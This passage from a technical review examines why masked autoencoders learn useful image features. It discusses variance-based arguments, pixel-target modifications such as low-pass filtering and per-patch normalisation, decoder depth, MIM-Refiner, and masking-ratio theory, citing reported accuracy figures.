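Ramesh and colleagues dispute the comparison. Because a few directions explain most of the variance, a bottom subspace has to include nearly all the directions to explain even a fifth of it, so the classifier trained on the bottom subspace received far more numbers per image than the one trained on the top. They instead compared groups with equal numbers of directions. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell with variance, and the group with the least variance gave 20%, where guessing among ten categories gives 10%. They conclude that the top subspace is the most informative and that the others repeat much of the same information. They say their numbers are compatible with Balestriero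 and LeCun's and only the interpretation differs.

If a few directions hold most of the pixel variance, an encoder can store them in a few features and leave nearly all its width for other content. This weakens the claim that pixel reconstruction wastes capacity. Any waste would then be mainly in training time.

### The order of learning

High-variance directions have an advantage during training, which a single direction is enough to illustrate. Suppose a linear network has to learn a weight $a_j$ for direction $j$, whose variance is $\sigma_j^2$, and the correct weight is 1. This direction contributes $\sigma_j^2(1-a_j)^2$ to the squared error. A step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the remaining gap to

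$$(1 - a_j)_{\text{new}} = (1 - 2\eta\sigma_j^2)\,(1 - a_j)$$

With small training steps, a direction with a hundredth of another's variance takes about a hundred times as many steps to learn. Larger steps don't remove the difference, because they make the weights of the high-variance directions overshoot and diverge. Ramesh and colleagues found that the variances in many of their datasets span a factor of more than a million. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, can reduce the imbalance.

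Balestriero and LeCun looked for this order in deep autoencoders. At successive stages of training, they projected the networks' reconstructions onto the principal directions of the data and compared them with the originals. In both convolutional and fully connected networks, the reconstructions matched the originals early in training along the highest-variance directions and much later along the lowest-variance ones.

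Refinetti and Goldt derived the same order for small nonlinear networks in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022). These networks learn each direction at a speed that scales with its variance. In a network with three hidden units, the error fell in stages, and its plateaus matched the error of principal component analysis with successively more directions.

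Autoencoders do not always learn directions in order of variance. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) tracked the 13 directions of greatest variance in data from the Ising model, which simulates a grid of tiny magnets, and found that autoencoders learned them mostly at the same time. These data differ greatly from photographs, so the result limits the general claim but does not contradict the measurements on images.

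Balestriero and LeCun use this learning order to explain why masked autoencoders need such long training. They argue that reconstructions look good once the network has learned the top subspace, while the features that help recognition are still forming. He and colleagues did find that MAE accuracy keeps rising for a long time. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* (Bisulco, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was still rising after 1,500 passes through the data, particularly for larger models. But slow improvement has several possible causes, and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that something other than the position of the useful content may be responsible.

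*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* reports experiments in which continuing to train an autoencoder without masks could lower its reconstruction error while its linear-probing accuracy got worse. This fits badly with the explanation that reconstruction simply learns the useful features last, because longer training should then help an ordinary autoencoder too.

### Why masking can help and Gaussian noise cannot

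Ordinary reconstruction is the case that the variance argument fits best. Balestriero and LeCun also analysed linear networks that receive a corrupted image $X'$ and have to output the clean one. Theorem 3 states that the best $K$ features come from the directions $v$ with the largest values of

$$\frac{v^\top S X^\top X S^\top v}{v^\top G\,v}, \qquad S = E[X'], \quad G = E[X'X'^\top]$$

where the averages run over the random corruption. The numerator measures how much of the clean images a feature predicts, and the denominator measures how strongly the feature varies on corrupted ones.

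Suppose the corruption adds independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel. Then $S = X$, and $G$ equals $XX^\top$ plus a constant $c$ on the diagonal. A principal direction with variance $s$ has the score $s^2/(s + c)$. This score rises with $s$ for any $c$, so the directions keep their order and the encoder selects the same top subspace. Gaussian noise of any strength therefore leaves the resulting linear classifier unchanged, whatever the recognition task (Corollary 3.1).

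Masking has a different effect on the denominator. If each pixel disappears independently with probability $\rho$, and $C = XX^\top$, the score becomes proportional to

$$\frac{v^\top C^2 v}{v^\top\big[(1-\rho)\,C + \rho\operatorname{diag} C\big]v}$$

The matrix $\operatorname{diag} C$ holds each pixel's variance. When pixels differ in variance, this term penalises features that rely on the most variable ones, which can change the order of the directions. When all pixels have the same variance, the term is a constant on the diagonal, and masking single pixels affects the order no more than Gaussian noise does. Medina Moreira and colleagues' theorem has a similar limitation. Masking whole patches replaces the diagonal with blocks of covariances between pixels in the same patch, which can change the order even if every pixel has the same variance.

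Balestriero and LeCun calculated how the alignment changes when single pixels, 2 by 2 patches or 4 by 4 patches are masked, hiding up to 99% of the image. On CIFAR-100, where the alignment was poor, masking improved it, especially for encoders with few features. On a dataset of handwritten Arabic digits, where the alignment was already good, every mask larger than one pixel made it worse. The best patch size also varied between datasets, so someone who doesn't know the later task has no obvious way to choose it.

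These results concern a loss over the whole image, including visible pixels. An MAE's loss covers only the hidden patches, so capturing a pixel's own variance does not lower it. The variance argument therefore applies to MAEs only for large-scale variation that patches share.

Bizeul and colleagues masked principal components instead of patches. They hid a random subset of each image's components, chosen to explain a fixed share of the variance, and trained the network to predict them from the rest. This mask does not completely remove any region of the picture. They trained small transformers on TinyImageNet and tuned the masking ratio for both methods. Linear-probing accuracy was 22.5% with the component mask and 15.5% with an ordinary MAE. After fine-tuning, the accuracies were 44.5% and 42.8%.

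The size of the gain may not carry over to larger encoders and images, but the method's success shows that the linear theory is incomplete. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, so a linear network could not predict the hidden ones from the visible ones and would learn nothing. Bizeul and colleagues' networks must have used nonlinear relations between components, which Theorems 1 and 3 do not cover.

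### Equal error, unequal features

Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders built on ResNet34, a convolutional network, to show that reconstruction error is a poor measure of feature quality. They used Imagenette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct its input. The other had the same design and training settings, plus a linear classifier on the encoder's output whose label loss also trained the encoder.

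The two networks reached the same reconstruction error on both training and test images, but the one with the label loss classified images far better with both linear and nonlinear probes. In the paper, accuracy at a given reconstruction error ranges from 50% to almost 90%, and the poster gives an example of 60% against 86%. The same pattern appeared for every encoder output size tested.

This is strong evidence that a low pixel error does not guarantee good features, but it is also evidence against the simplest version of the waste argument. If pixel content had filled the encoder's output, adding label information would have displaced some of it and raised the reconstruction error. The error didn't rise, so the encoder had room for both, and the pixel loss merely did little to organise its features by category. Ten categories take up little space, however, and a harder task might have raised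 the error.

Balestriero and LeCun accept much of this. They write that the output of a large enough autoencoder "can (and will at the end of training)" include features useful for perception, because it has space for both the top and bottom subspaces. Higher image resolution and more complex backgrounds add directions to the top subspace, so they require a larger autoencoder. By their account, the objection applies fully only to encoders that are small for their data or have not trained for long enough, so results with very large encoders are directly relevant to it.

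Other work also suggests that lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee more useful representations. In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026), Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues analysed a mathematical example in which a linear autoencoder reached a lower test error than nonlinear ones but missed part of the hidden structure. The nonlinear autoencoders with a suitable activation function supported better classification. Bisulco and colleagues found that reconstruction error predicted neither linear-probing nor fine-tuned accuracy among MAEs with different masking ratios and patch sizes. Changing the mask also changes how much of the hidden content is predictable, so errors from different masks are hard to compare.

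*The 'Ill-Posed' Reconstruction Gap of Masked Autoencoders*, Ghandikota's Brown University senior thesis, supervised by Balestriero, examines 586 MAE training runs on Imagenette, all with a 75% masking ratio. The runs combined two encoder sizes, five decoders and three learning rates. Ghandikota sorted them into narrow bins by validation error and measured the gap between the highest and lowest linear-probing accuracy in each bin. The gap ranged from 55.6 to 64.9 percentage points across the ten combinations of encoder and decoder. The rank correlation between error and accuracy was weak, from about -0.2 to +0.2. A smaller set of runs on ImageNet-100 gave gaps of 50 to 60 points.

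Most of the runs had an extra label loss, so these figures don't show how much ordinary MAEs vary. The total loss was the reconstruction error plus $\alpha$ times the classification error of a linear probe, and $\alpha$ took 13 values from -1 to 1. Positive values trained the encoder to make the labels easier to predict, and negative values did the opposite. Runs with the largest positive $\alpha$ ended at about 73 to 75% accuracy, while those with negative $\alpha$ ended at about 9 to 11%, which is chance for ten categories. Most of the gap in each bin therefore comes from the sign of $\alpha$.

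The runs with $\alpha = 0$ are the only ordinary MAEs in the set, and they also scored about 9 to 11%. It would be very surprising if an ordinary MAE's features were useless to a linear classifier. A more likely explanation is that the probe, which trained jointly with the encoder, learned nothing because its loss was multiplied by zero. Accuracy jumped between $\alpha = 0$ and the smallest positive value tested, 0.0001. This may be because the probe began to learn, though Ghandikota interprets it as a sharp transition in what the encoder learns. Adam, the optimiser in these runs, adjusts its steps for the size of the gradients, so even a tiny positive $\alpha$ could train the probe almost normally.

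The thesis also reports that transformer decoders weaken the link between error and accuracy about ten times as much as a linear decoder does. It bases this comparison on the tube volume, which multiplies the accuracy gap in each bin by the bin's width and sums the results. With the smaller encoder, the volume was 132 for the linear decoder and between 916 and 1,270 for the transformer decoders, but the accuracy gap was almost the same, at 63.5 points for the linear decoder and 62.9 to 63.9 for the transformer decoders. The difference in volume therefore comes mostly from the wider range of errors that the transformer decoders covered. Measuring how far MAEs with equal error differ would require repeating the runs without any label loss and training a separate probe on each frozen encoder.

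## Changing the pixel target and the decoder

Researchers disagree about which part of the pixel target wastes capacity. Bao and colleagues argued that it is fine texture, and Liu and colleagues took the same view in *Improving Pixel-based MIM*. Balestriero and LeCun argued that it is coarse brightness and colour, where most pixel variance lies, after finding that a network classified images better from their low-variance content. Researchers have tried both smoothing the target, which should improve the features if fine texture is the problem, and removing its coarse brightness, which should improve them if brightness is the problem.

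Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness or colour changes across an image. The gradual darkening of the gravel towards one side of the photograph is a low frequency, and the alternation of pebbles and shadows is a high one.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. In an image 224 pixels wide, a wave of frequency 40 completes 40 cycles from edge to edge, so each cycle is 5.6 pixels long. To filter an image, a program deletes some of the waves and adds up the rest.

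### Smoothing the target

*PixMIM* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the group behind *Improving Pixel-based MIM*, tested the fine-texture version. It removes every wave above a cutoff frequency from the image and uses the result as the target for the hidden patches, leaving the visible patches unchanged. A cutoff of 40 keeps about a tenth of the waves. The finest of these complete nearly three cycles across a 16-pixel patch, enough to show the edge of the dog's leg but not its hairs.

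Liu and colleagues trained a ViT-Base, a smaller encoder than ViT-Large, on ImageNet-1K for 300 passes. With the cutoff at 40, linear-probing accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.7%, and the segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 43.9 to 45.3. Fine-tuned accuracy stayed at 82.8%. The gains were smaller at cutoffs of 30 and 50. They argue that a low cutoff also deletes the edges of objects, while a high one lets too much texture through.

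PixMIM also crops the training images more gently, so its main results don't measure the effect of the filter alone. The usual random crop keeps 68.3% of the main object on average, and the encoder receives only 17.1% of the object after masking. The gentler crop raises the encoder's share to 22.1%. Linear probing accuracy was 62.5% with the gentler crop alone and 63.3% with both the crop and the filter.

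It is less clear why the filter helps. Much of what it deletes from a hidden patch is unpredictable, like the positions of the pebbles, and this detail adds noise to each gradient but doesn't change its average direction. The benefit could come from steadier training rather than freed capacity. Averaged over 50,000 validation images, PixMIM reconstructed high frequencies worse than the MAE, as intended, and low frequencies slightly better. Competition for capacity would produce that pattern, but so would a less noisy target.

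### Cutting the target to its largest components

Kaiming He and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 and got the opposite result. They applied principal component analysis to the patches and had the MAE predict only the 96 largest coefficients of each hidden patch instead of its 768 pixel values. The largest components hold the broad patterns within a patch, so this target also loses fine detail. Linear-probing accuracy fell from 73.5% to 72.3% and fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 84.6%. They concluded that high-frequency detail is useful to the method.

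Linear accuracy changed by 1.2 points in both experiments, but in opposite directions. This difference is hard to explain by one experiment discarding too much of the target, because the 96-coefficient target keeps an eighth of the values and PixMIM's filter keeps a tenth.

Encoder size may explain the difference. He and colleagues trained a ViT-Large for 800 passes, and a larger network may be able to model fine detail that would take up too much of a ViT-Base's capacity. This fits the idea of limited capacity, but Liu and colleagues tested only ViT-Base and left larger models to future work. The procedures also differ. PixMIM filters the whole image, so a smoothed value just inside a hidden patch mixes in some of the visible pixels next to it, which makes the target slightly easier to predict. This doesn't happen with principal components computed from a single patch.

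### What normalising each patch does

The standard MAE recipe now includes another change to the target, per-patch normalisation. The program computes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the 768 values in a hidden patch, and the network predicts

$$z = \frac{x - m}{s}$$

instead of the raw values $x$. To see what this changes, let $\hat{x}$ be a prediction of the raw patch and $\hat{m}$ its mean. The raw error splits into two parts:

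$$\frac{1}{768}\lVert \hat{x} - x\rVert^2 = (\hat{m} - m)^2 + \frac{1}{768}\big\lVert (\hat{x} - \hat{m}) - (x - m)\big\rVert^2$$

The first part is the error in the patch's average brightness, and the second is the error in the pattern around that average. If a network predicts the correct average for every pixel, its error on the patch is $s^2$. A patch containing a sharp edge, with $s = 0.2$, then adds 16 times as much to the loss as a nearly flat one with $s = 0.05$.

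Normalisation removes both effects. Every target has mean 0 and variance 1, so predicting how bright the hidden gravel is no longer reduces the loss, and a blank prediction has a loss of 1 on every patch. All three colours share one mean, however, so the tint of a patch remains in the target.

Subtracting the mean mostly removes low frequencies. Take a wave that runs straight across the image with a cycle of $L$ pixels. The share of its variance that lies in differences between patch averages is about

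$$\left(\frac{\sin(16\pi/L)}{16\pi/L}\right)^2$$

Normalisation removes mostly coarse content. It removes 98% of the variance of a wave that completes one cycle across the whole image, 41% for a cycle of 32 pixels, and less than 1% for the 5.6-pixel cycle at PixMIM's cutoff.

In He and colleagues' experiments, normalizing the target pixels within each patch raised linear-probing accuracy from 73.5% to 73.9% and fine-tuned accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4%. With 1,600 pre-training epochs, the fine-tuned gain was 0.3 points for ViT-Base, 0.8 for ViT-Large and 0.7 for ViT-Huge. On ADE20K, the gain was 0.1 points for ViT-Base and 1.8 for ViT-Large.

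Four years later, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger test using Pixio, an enlarged MAE trained on 2 billion images from the web. In an ablation in its supplement, normalising the patches raised the ADE20K score from 45.0 to 46.8 and cut the depth estimation error on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, from 0.359 to 0.321.

The training loss was higher with normalisation, 0.493 against 0.388, although the features were better. The two losses are on different scales. With normalisation, predicting zero for every pixel gives a loss of 1, so the network accounted for about half of the variation within the hidden patches. Normalisation probably increases the unpredictable share, because dividing by a small $s$ magnifies camera noise in nearly flat patches such as clear sky. The gain from ignoring average brightness, or from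 giving every patch equal weight, evidently outweighs this. These experiments don't test subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation separately, so they don't show which matters more.

### Hiding and predicting frequencies

*Masked Frequency Modeling for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) masks frequencies instead of patches. For each image, the method removes all frequencies either above or below a cutoff of 16, which corresponds to a cycle of 14 pixels. At this cutoff, an image that keeps only the low frequencies looks very blurred. The encoder receives the filtered image with every patch present, and a single linear layer predicts the missing frequencies.

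After 300 epochs of pre-training and then fine-tuning, a ViT-Base reached 82.4% accuracy when it had been pre-trained to predict only high frequencies, 82.3% when it had predicted only low frequencies, and 83.1% when one of the two was chosen at random for each image. Pre-training the network to reproduce the complete image gave 76.5%, below the 81.8% of a ViT-Base trained on labels alone.

So both bands have some use as targets, though fine-tuning is a coarse measure and a difference of 0.1 points means little. The result for high frequencies is also weaker evidence about MAEs than it seems. A blurred leg still shows where its sharp outline must lie, so fine detail is far easier to predict from a blurred picture than from patches elsewhere in the image, as an MAE must.

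The same experiments give slight support to the coarse version of the objection. Squared error summed over all the waves equals squared error summed over all the pixels, up to a constant. Its gradients are proportional to the size of each error, so the strong low-frequency waves dominate. Xie and colleagues got 82.5% with the squared distance and 83.1% with the plain distance, whose gradient is the same size for strong and faint waves.

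The benefit also depends on the architecture. Pre-training ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to sharpen blurred images or enlarge shrunken ones did not improve its accuracy, which was 78.0% for deblurring and 77.9% for enlarging, against 78.1% for training from scratch. *Masked Frequency Modeling* suggests that convolutions already capture fine detail well, whereas a ViT benefits from being trained to do so. *Frequency-Guided Masking for Enhanced Vision Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) criticises *Masked Frequency Modeling* for using the same frequency cutoff for every image, and instead fits the mask to each image's frequencies.

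Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil is in the Frequency*, kept MAE's patch masking but changed what the model predicts. They started from the observation that low frequencies dominated the Fourier spectra of MAE reconstructions and some high frequencies were missing. A year later, a different group made the opposite complaint in PixMIM, that an MAE focuses heavily on high-frequency detail.

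Both descriptions can be accurate. Squared error blurs the reconstruction, but the encoder may still have to pass on fine detail from the visible patches so that the decoder can continue an edge into a hidden patch.

Hao Liu and colleagues first replaced the pixel target with the image's Fourier spectrum. For a ViT-Base trained for 800 epochs, linear-probing accuracy fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, and fine-tuned accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.2%. They call the problem over-smoothing, in which the network captures the overall layout but loses useful local detail. They then gave the MAE two decoders, one for pixels and one for frequencies, which raised linear-probing accuracy to 72.5% and fine-tuned accuracy to 84.4%. Also converting each decoder's output to the other form and requiring it to match the true image there raised these figures to 75.3% and 84.8%.

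Squared error is the same in pixels and in waves, so switching from one to the other cannot alone explain the collapse. The spectrum covers the whole image, including the visible patches, and He and colleagues had found that including visible patches in the loss lowers accuracy. The frequency loss also gives extra weight to waves with large errors. The designers meant this to help with frequencies that are hard to learn, but the largest errors may often belong to the strong low-frequency waves, which would produce the smoothing they describe. Some of the gain from the combined design may also come from the additional decoder, which has eight blocks.

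### How far the results agree

The two versions of the objection are partly compatible because they concern opposite ends of the frequency spectrum, so someone could accept both and apply both remedies. PixMIM removes wavelengths shorter than 5.6 pixels, and normalisation removes brightness differences between patches. Neither removes the frequencies in between, which contain most of the outline of a dog's leg.

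The evidence is stronger for normalisation than for smoothing. Normalisation improved features at every encoder size He and colleagues tested, and again on 2 billion images. The evidence for smoothing comes mainly from ViT-Base encoders, and He and colleagues' result with a principal-component target contradicts it for a larger encoder. On balance, the experiments with targets support the coarse version of the objection more than the older complaint about texture.

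Apart from Pixio, all these experiments date from 2021 to 2024, and the detailed comparisons used ImageNet-1K and encoders that are small by current standards. They are more useful as a history of the dispute than as a guide to what a current large model needs. Nobody seems to have repeated the low-pass experiment at Pixio's scale.

### Features are best before the last block

Yang and colleagues measured which encoder layers the pixel loss affects most by freezing the MAE encoders that He and colleagues had released and testing the features after different blocks. They tested classification with k-nearest neighbours (k-NN), which gives an image the most common label among the training images with the most similar features, and tested segmentation and depth with linear layers. The table shows the results for ViT-Huge, which has 32 blocks.

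| Encoder block | k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K (%) | ADE20K segmentation (higher is better) | NYUv2 depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 0.612 |
| 20 | 61.9 | 38.4 | 0.564 |
| 24 | 62.1 | 37.4 | 0.574 |
| 28 | 60.1 | 36.3 | 0.583 |
| 32 (last) | 55.0 | 35.1 | 0.593 |

Features are best around block 20 for segmentation and depth, and slightly later for classification. In the 24-block ViT-Large, they peak around blocks 18 to 21. The last blocks make the features worse for all three tasks. Depth estimation depends more on geometry than on object categories, so these blocks are not replacing information about objects with other generally useful information.

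In *MIM-Refiner*, Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (2024) compared how much each encoder block improves the reconstruction with how much it improves k-NN accuracy. Early blocks improve both. Middle blocks raise k-NN accuracy steeply but hardly change the reconstruction. Late blocks improve the reconstruction faster again, while k-NN accuracy falls. Like He and colleagues, they conclude that the last encoder blocks take over part of a small decoder's work. They found that the problem gets worse as the encoder grows, because the decoder eventually cannot lower the loss any further by itself.

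Yang and colleagues make the same conjecture. If it is right, about a third of the ViT-Huge encoder does work that researchers had meant to discard with the decoder. This is the most concrete form of the waste argument because it identifies which blocks the pixel loss takes up. It also implies that the remedy may be to change the decoder rather than the target.

### Deeper decoders

He and colleagues provided the first evidence on decoder depth, finding that linear-probing accuracy with a ViT-Large levelled off at 73.5% with eight decoder blocks and was 73.3% with twelve. Alkin and colleagues cited this as a reason to doubt that a larger decoder would help. They also noted that enlarging the decoder takes much more computation, because it processes all the patches and not just the visible quarter, and that late blocks also deteriorate in CrossMAE, a variant that can use a deeper decoder.

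Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ViT-Huge encoder on ImageNet-21K, which has about 13 million images, and got very different results. The table gives the encoder's k-NN accuracy on ImageNet-1K, in per cent, for decoders of different depths and widths.

| Decoder width | 8 blocks | 16 blocks | 32 blocks | 48 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32.6 | 38.6 | 47.2 | 43.7 |
| 384 | 35.2 | 48.6 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
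| 512 | 35.3 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 57.6 |
| 768 | 44.2 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 32.0 |

Increasing the decoder's depth from the original MAE's eight blocks to 32, while keeping its width of 512, raised accuracy by 20.5 points, with most of the gain coming from the first eight added blocks. The ADE20K score rose from 35.8 to 40.4, and the depth error fell from 0.431 to 0.410. A decoder like this is still small beside a large encoder. In the biggest Pixio model, the decoder has 103 million parameters and the encoder has 5.4 billion.

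However, the baseline in this comparison is weak. The new encoder reached 35.3% with the original decoder, while the released MAE, which has nearly the same design but was trained on ImageNet-1K, reached 55.0%. The released model probably benefits from being trained on the same dataset used for the test, and its smaller patches may also help. Some of the 20-point gain may therefore reflect how badly the old decoder suits more varied images, so other MAEs might not gain as much from more depth.

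The bottom row of the table shows that a decoder can also be too powerful. At a width of 768, accuracy peaked at 16 blocks and fell to 32.0% at 48, below the original design, while segmentation fell to 26.7. Yang and colleagues suggest that an oversized model may memorise visual detail instead of learning features that transfer. They also suggest that a strong decoder can make the encoder "lazy". The decoder can combine features from all the visible patches, so it can work out that the picture contains a dog even when those features describe little more than local colours and edges. The loss then falls without the encoder having to represent the dog, and researchers keep only the encoder.

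So the decoder needs enough capacity to turn features into pixels, but not so much that it also does the recognition. This account explains the rise and fall in the table, though Yang and colleagues did not directly measure what the encoder or decoder represented in each case.

Yang and colleagues report a block-by-block profile for the finished 5.4-billion-parameter Pixio encoder, trained with a 32-block decoder. Its last block scored 50.2 on ADE20K and its best block 50.7, a gap of 0.5 points, compared with 3.3 points for the MAE's ViT-Huge. The gap almost vanished for depth estimation, but for k-NN classification it was still 2.4 points, with 68.4% at the last block against 70.8% at block 30 of 48. They take this as confirmation that a weak decoder caused the larger gap in the MAE. Pixio also differs from the MAE in its data, its masks and its number of class tokens (extra vectors that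 gather information about the whole image), so the comparison doesn't isolate the decoder. A cleaner test would compare the profiles of two encoders that differ only in the depth of the decoder they were trained with.

### Passing shallow features to the decoder

Another way to reduce how much texture the late blocks must retain is to supply the decoder with fine detail from earlier layers. Liu and colleagues did this after finding that training shifted weight towards the encoder's early layers. They apply a linear projection to the output of each of five earlier layers, spaced through the encoder and including the first, and give the decoder a learned weighted average of these and the last layer's output.

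For a ViT-Base trained for 300 passes, this raised linear-probing accuracy from 61.5% to 63.3% and the ADE20K score from 43.9 to 47.7. With 800 passes, the gains were 1.4 and 1.8 points. The last layer's features also contained less high-frequency content, as expected if the early layers were now supplying the detail.

An ablation tested whether low-level detail in particular was responsible. Adding only the first layer raised the segmentation score to 46.4, while adding a single deep layer raised it to 44.5. Linear-probing accuracy was nearly the same, at 61.9% and 61.7%. The shallow layer clearly helps, but there is little evidence that it frees the encoder to learn more about object categories. Using all 12 layers gave lower linear-probing and segmentation scores than using six, possibly because redundant layers make training harder.

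The method also improved networks trained on PixMIM's smoothed target, by 1.0 point under linear probing and 1.3 in segmentation. This gain from the extra layers suggests that fine texture is not the only problem. The smoothed target still contains edges and colours, and the decoder needs information about them to reconstruct it.

Yang and colleagues tried the same idea on a larger scale. They joined features from four stages of the encoder and fed them to the decoder, but the supplement to *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* describes the improvements as marginal and inconsistent across tasks. A deeper decoder may already do most of the work that the shallow features would have taken off the encoder. The two groups also combined the layers differently, so the decoder's depth is only one possible explanation.

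### Retraining the late blocks

MIM-Refiner, by Alkin and colleagues, leaves pre-training unchanged and improves the encoder afterwards. It attaches small output networks, called heads, to the last blocks of a pre-trained masked-image model, eight in ViT-Large and twelve in ViT-Huge. It then trains the model for a few more epochs on ImageNet-1K, without labels, using a contrastive loss. Each head pulls an image's features towards those of its nearest neighbour among recently processed images and pushes them away from those of the other images in the batch.

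For an MAE with a ViT-Large encoder, k-NN accuracy rose from 60.6% to 81.5%, and linear-probing accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.8%. The linear test may use the last four blocks, so its starting figure is higher than He and colleagues' 73.5%. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose from 14.3% to 57.8%. The ADE20K score of a simple classifier on frozen features rose from 33.6 to 37.3, so the benefit extended beyond ImageNet's categories.

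Most of this gain comes from the contrastive loss, which groups similar images together, rather than from recovering knowledge that reconstruction had obscured in the late blocks. The best intermediate block of the released ViT-Huge reached about 62% in Yang and colleagues' k-NN test, and the refined ViT-Huge reaches 82.3% in Alkin and colleagues' version. Undoing the decline after the best block could account for only a fraction of that difference. In an ablation on another ViT-Huge, a single head on the last block gave 80.7% and twelve heads gave 82.3%, so access to the better intermediate features adds 1.6 points.

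The refinement adds little accuracy when the encoder is then fine-tuned with all the labels. In the models Alkin and colleagues tested this way, accuracy rose by 0.2 points or less on ImageNet-1K and by 0.2 to 0.6 points on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. This supports the milder reading of a low k-NN or linear score, that it largely reflects how the encoder arranges its features. The arrangement still matters to anyone who has few labels or can't retrain the encoder.

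The decline also occurs with targets other than pixels. The other ViT-Huge in the ablation was data2vec 2.0, which predicts features produced by a slowly updated copy of the network. Before refinement, its last block scored 48.0% in the k-NN test, compared with 58.1% for the MAE. Alkin and colleagues found the same peak in the middle blocks of several masked-image models, and they attribute it to the small decoder that each of these models uses. Replacing pixels with a more abstract target does not by itself stop the last encoder blocks from doing part of the decoder's work.

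## How the mask decides what can be predicted

The mask determines how much of a hidden patch the network can predict, and how, even though the patch's pixels are the same whichever other patches are hidden. If the program hides one patch on the dog's foreleg, the network can fill it in from the surrounding patches. If the program hides everything except one patch of gravel, nothing visible shows that there is a dog, so the leg is unpredictable detail.

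Random masks move between these extremes as the masking ratio rises. At a ratio of 10%, a hidden patch in the interior of the image almost always has a visible patch directly above, below or beside it. At 75% it has such a neighbor about 68% of the time, and at 90% about 34% of the time.

### How much to hide, and in what shape

He and colleagues varied the masking ratio for their ViT-Large. Linear-probing accuracy rose steadily from 54.6% at the lowest ratio to 73.5% at 75%. Fine-tuned accuracy varied much less. Fine-tuning worked well at ratios from 40% to 80%, and it beat training from scratch at every ratio they tried.

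"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" compares three ways of choosing which 75% of patches to hide. Linear-probing accuracy was 73.5% with random patches, 63.9% with large random blocks like those used in BEiT, and 66.0% with a regular grid that keeps one patch in four. Blocks made the task harder, with a higher training loss and blurrier reconstructions, and the grid made it easier, so feature quality doesn't simply follow task difficulty. In the grid, every hidden patch touches a visible one, at least at a corner, and the network can fill it in from there. Under large blocks, many hidden patches lie far from any visible one. When blocks covered only half of the image, accuracy rose to 72.3%.

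### Why both extremes fail

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma et al., 2023) explains the two failures with a model of how images are generated. Variables at the top, such as the kind of object in the scene, generate lower variables, such as the object's parts and then their textures, with some randomness added at each step. The lowest variables generate the pixels. Pixels don't influence each other directly, so any statistical link between two of them comes from variables higher up.

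Their first theorem states that for each mask there is a unique smallest set of variables that accounts for everything the visible and hidden pixels share. The second theorem states that an encoder trained on the MAE objective recovers this set, up to a one-to-one transformation.

If the mask hides half of the dog's foreleg, the hidden and visible halves share a variable for fur texture, so the encoder learns that texture. If it hides the whole leg, the leg and the visible patches share only higher-level variables, such as the one for the dog. But if the mask hides everything except one patch of the leg, all the information that patch carries about the rest of the dog passes through the leg's variables, and the encoder learns low-level content again.

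The theorems assume that every step of the process is invertible, so that an image preserves all the information about its causes. In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Bisulco and colleagues object that nobody has shown that natural images have such a hierarchy. The theory also doesn't separate useful content from nuisance detail. The light on the gravel links distant patches just as the dog does, so the encoder would recover both.

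Kong and colleagues tested the prediction with ViT-Base MAEs at five masking ratios. The table's first two columns give linear-probing accuracy on photographs and on drawings of the same categories, using a classifier trained only on photographs. Shape bias measures how much a classifier relies on an object's outline instead of its texture. The last column gives the score for locating objects on COCO, a detection benchmark, after fine-tuning.

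| Masking ratio | ImageNet-1K photographs (%) | ImageNet drawings (%) | Shape bias | COCO detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5 | 7.3 | 0.14 | 30.5 |
| 25% | 53.6 | 10.3 | 0.25 | 32.4 |
| 50% | 60.1 | 12.6 | 0.25 | 34.9 |
| 75% | 67.4 | 15.5 | 0.26 | 39.7 |
| 90% | 63.0 | 10.5 | 0.20 | 37.2 |

The decline beyond 75% fits the theory. Kong and colleagues also argue that features learned at 90% masking resemble those learned at 10%, but the table only partly supports this. The 90% encoder beats even the 50% encoder on photographs and in detection. On drawings, which have no natural texture, it falls below the 50% encoder, and its shape bias is also lower, so it does seem to rely more on texture.

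Kong and colleagues also changed the size of the masked pieces, keeping the masking ratio at 75% and the ViT's patches at 8 pixels. Linear-probing accuracy was 62.6% with 8-pixel pieces, 69.0% with 16-pixel and 73.3% with 32-pixel. They write that accuracy drops significantly at 32 pixels, which contradicts their own figures.

### Masking as a penalty on relying on one patch

Bisulco and colleagues derived the effect of the mask exactly for a linear network. Let each row of $X$ be an image, $A$ the encoder, $B$ the decoder and $m$ the masking ratio. A random mask $R$ sets the hidden patches to zero, and the network has to output the whole image. Averaged over all masks, the loss is

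$$E_R\lVert X - (R\odot X)AB\rVert^2 = \lVert X-(1-m)XAB\rVert^2 + m(1-m)\lVert GAB\rVert^2$$

where $G^\top G$ is the pixel covariance matrix $X^\top X$ with every entry that links two different patches set to zero. The first term is the error of the average reconstruction. The second measures how much the reconstruction changes from one mask to another, and it acts as a regulariser, a penalty that steers the network towards some solutions and away from others.

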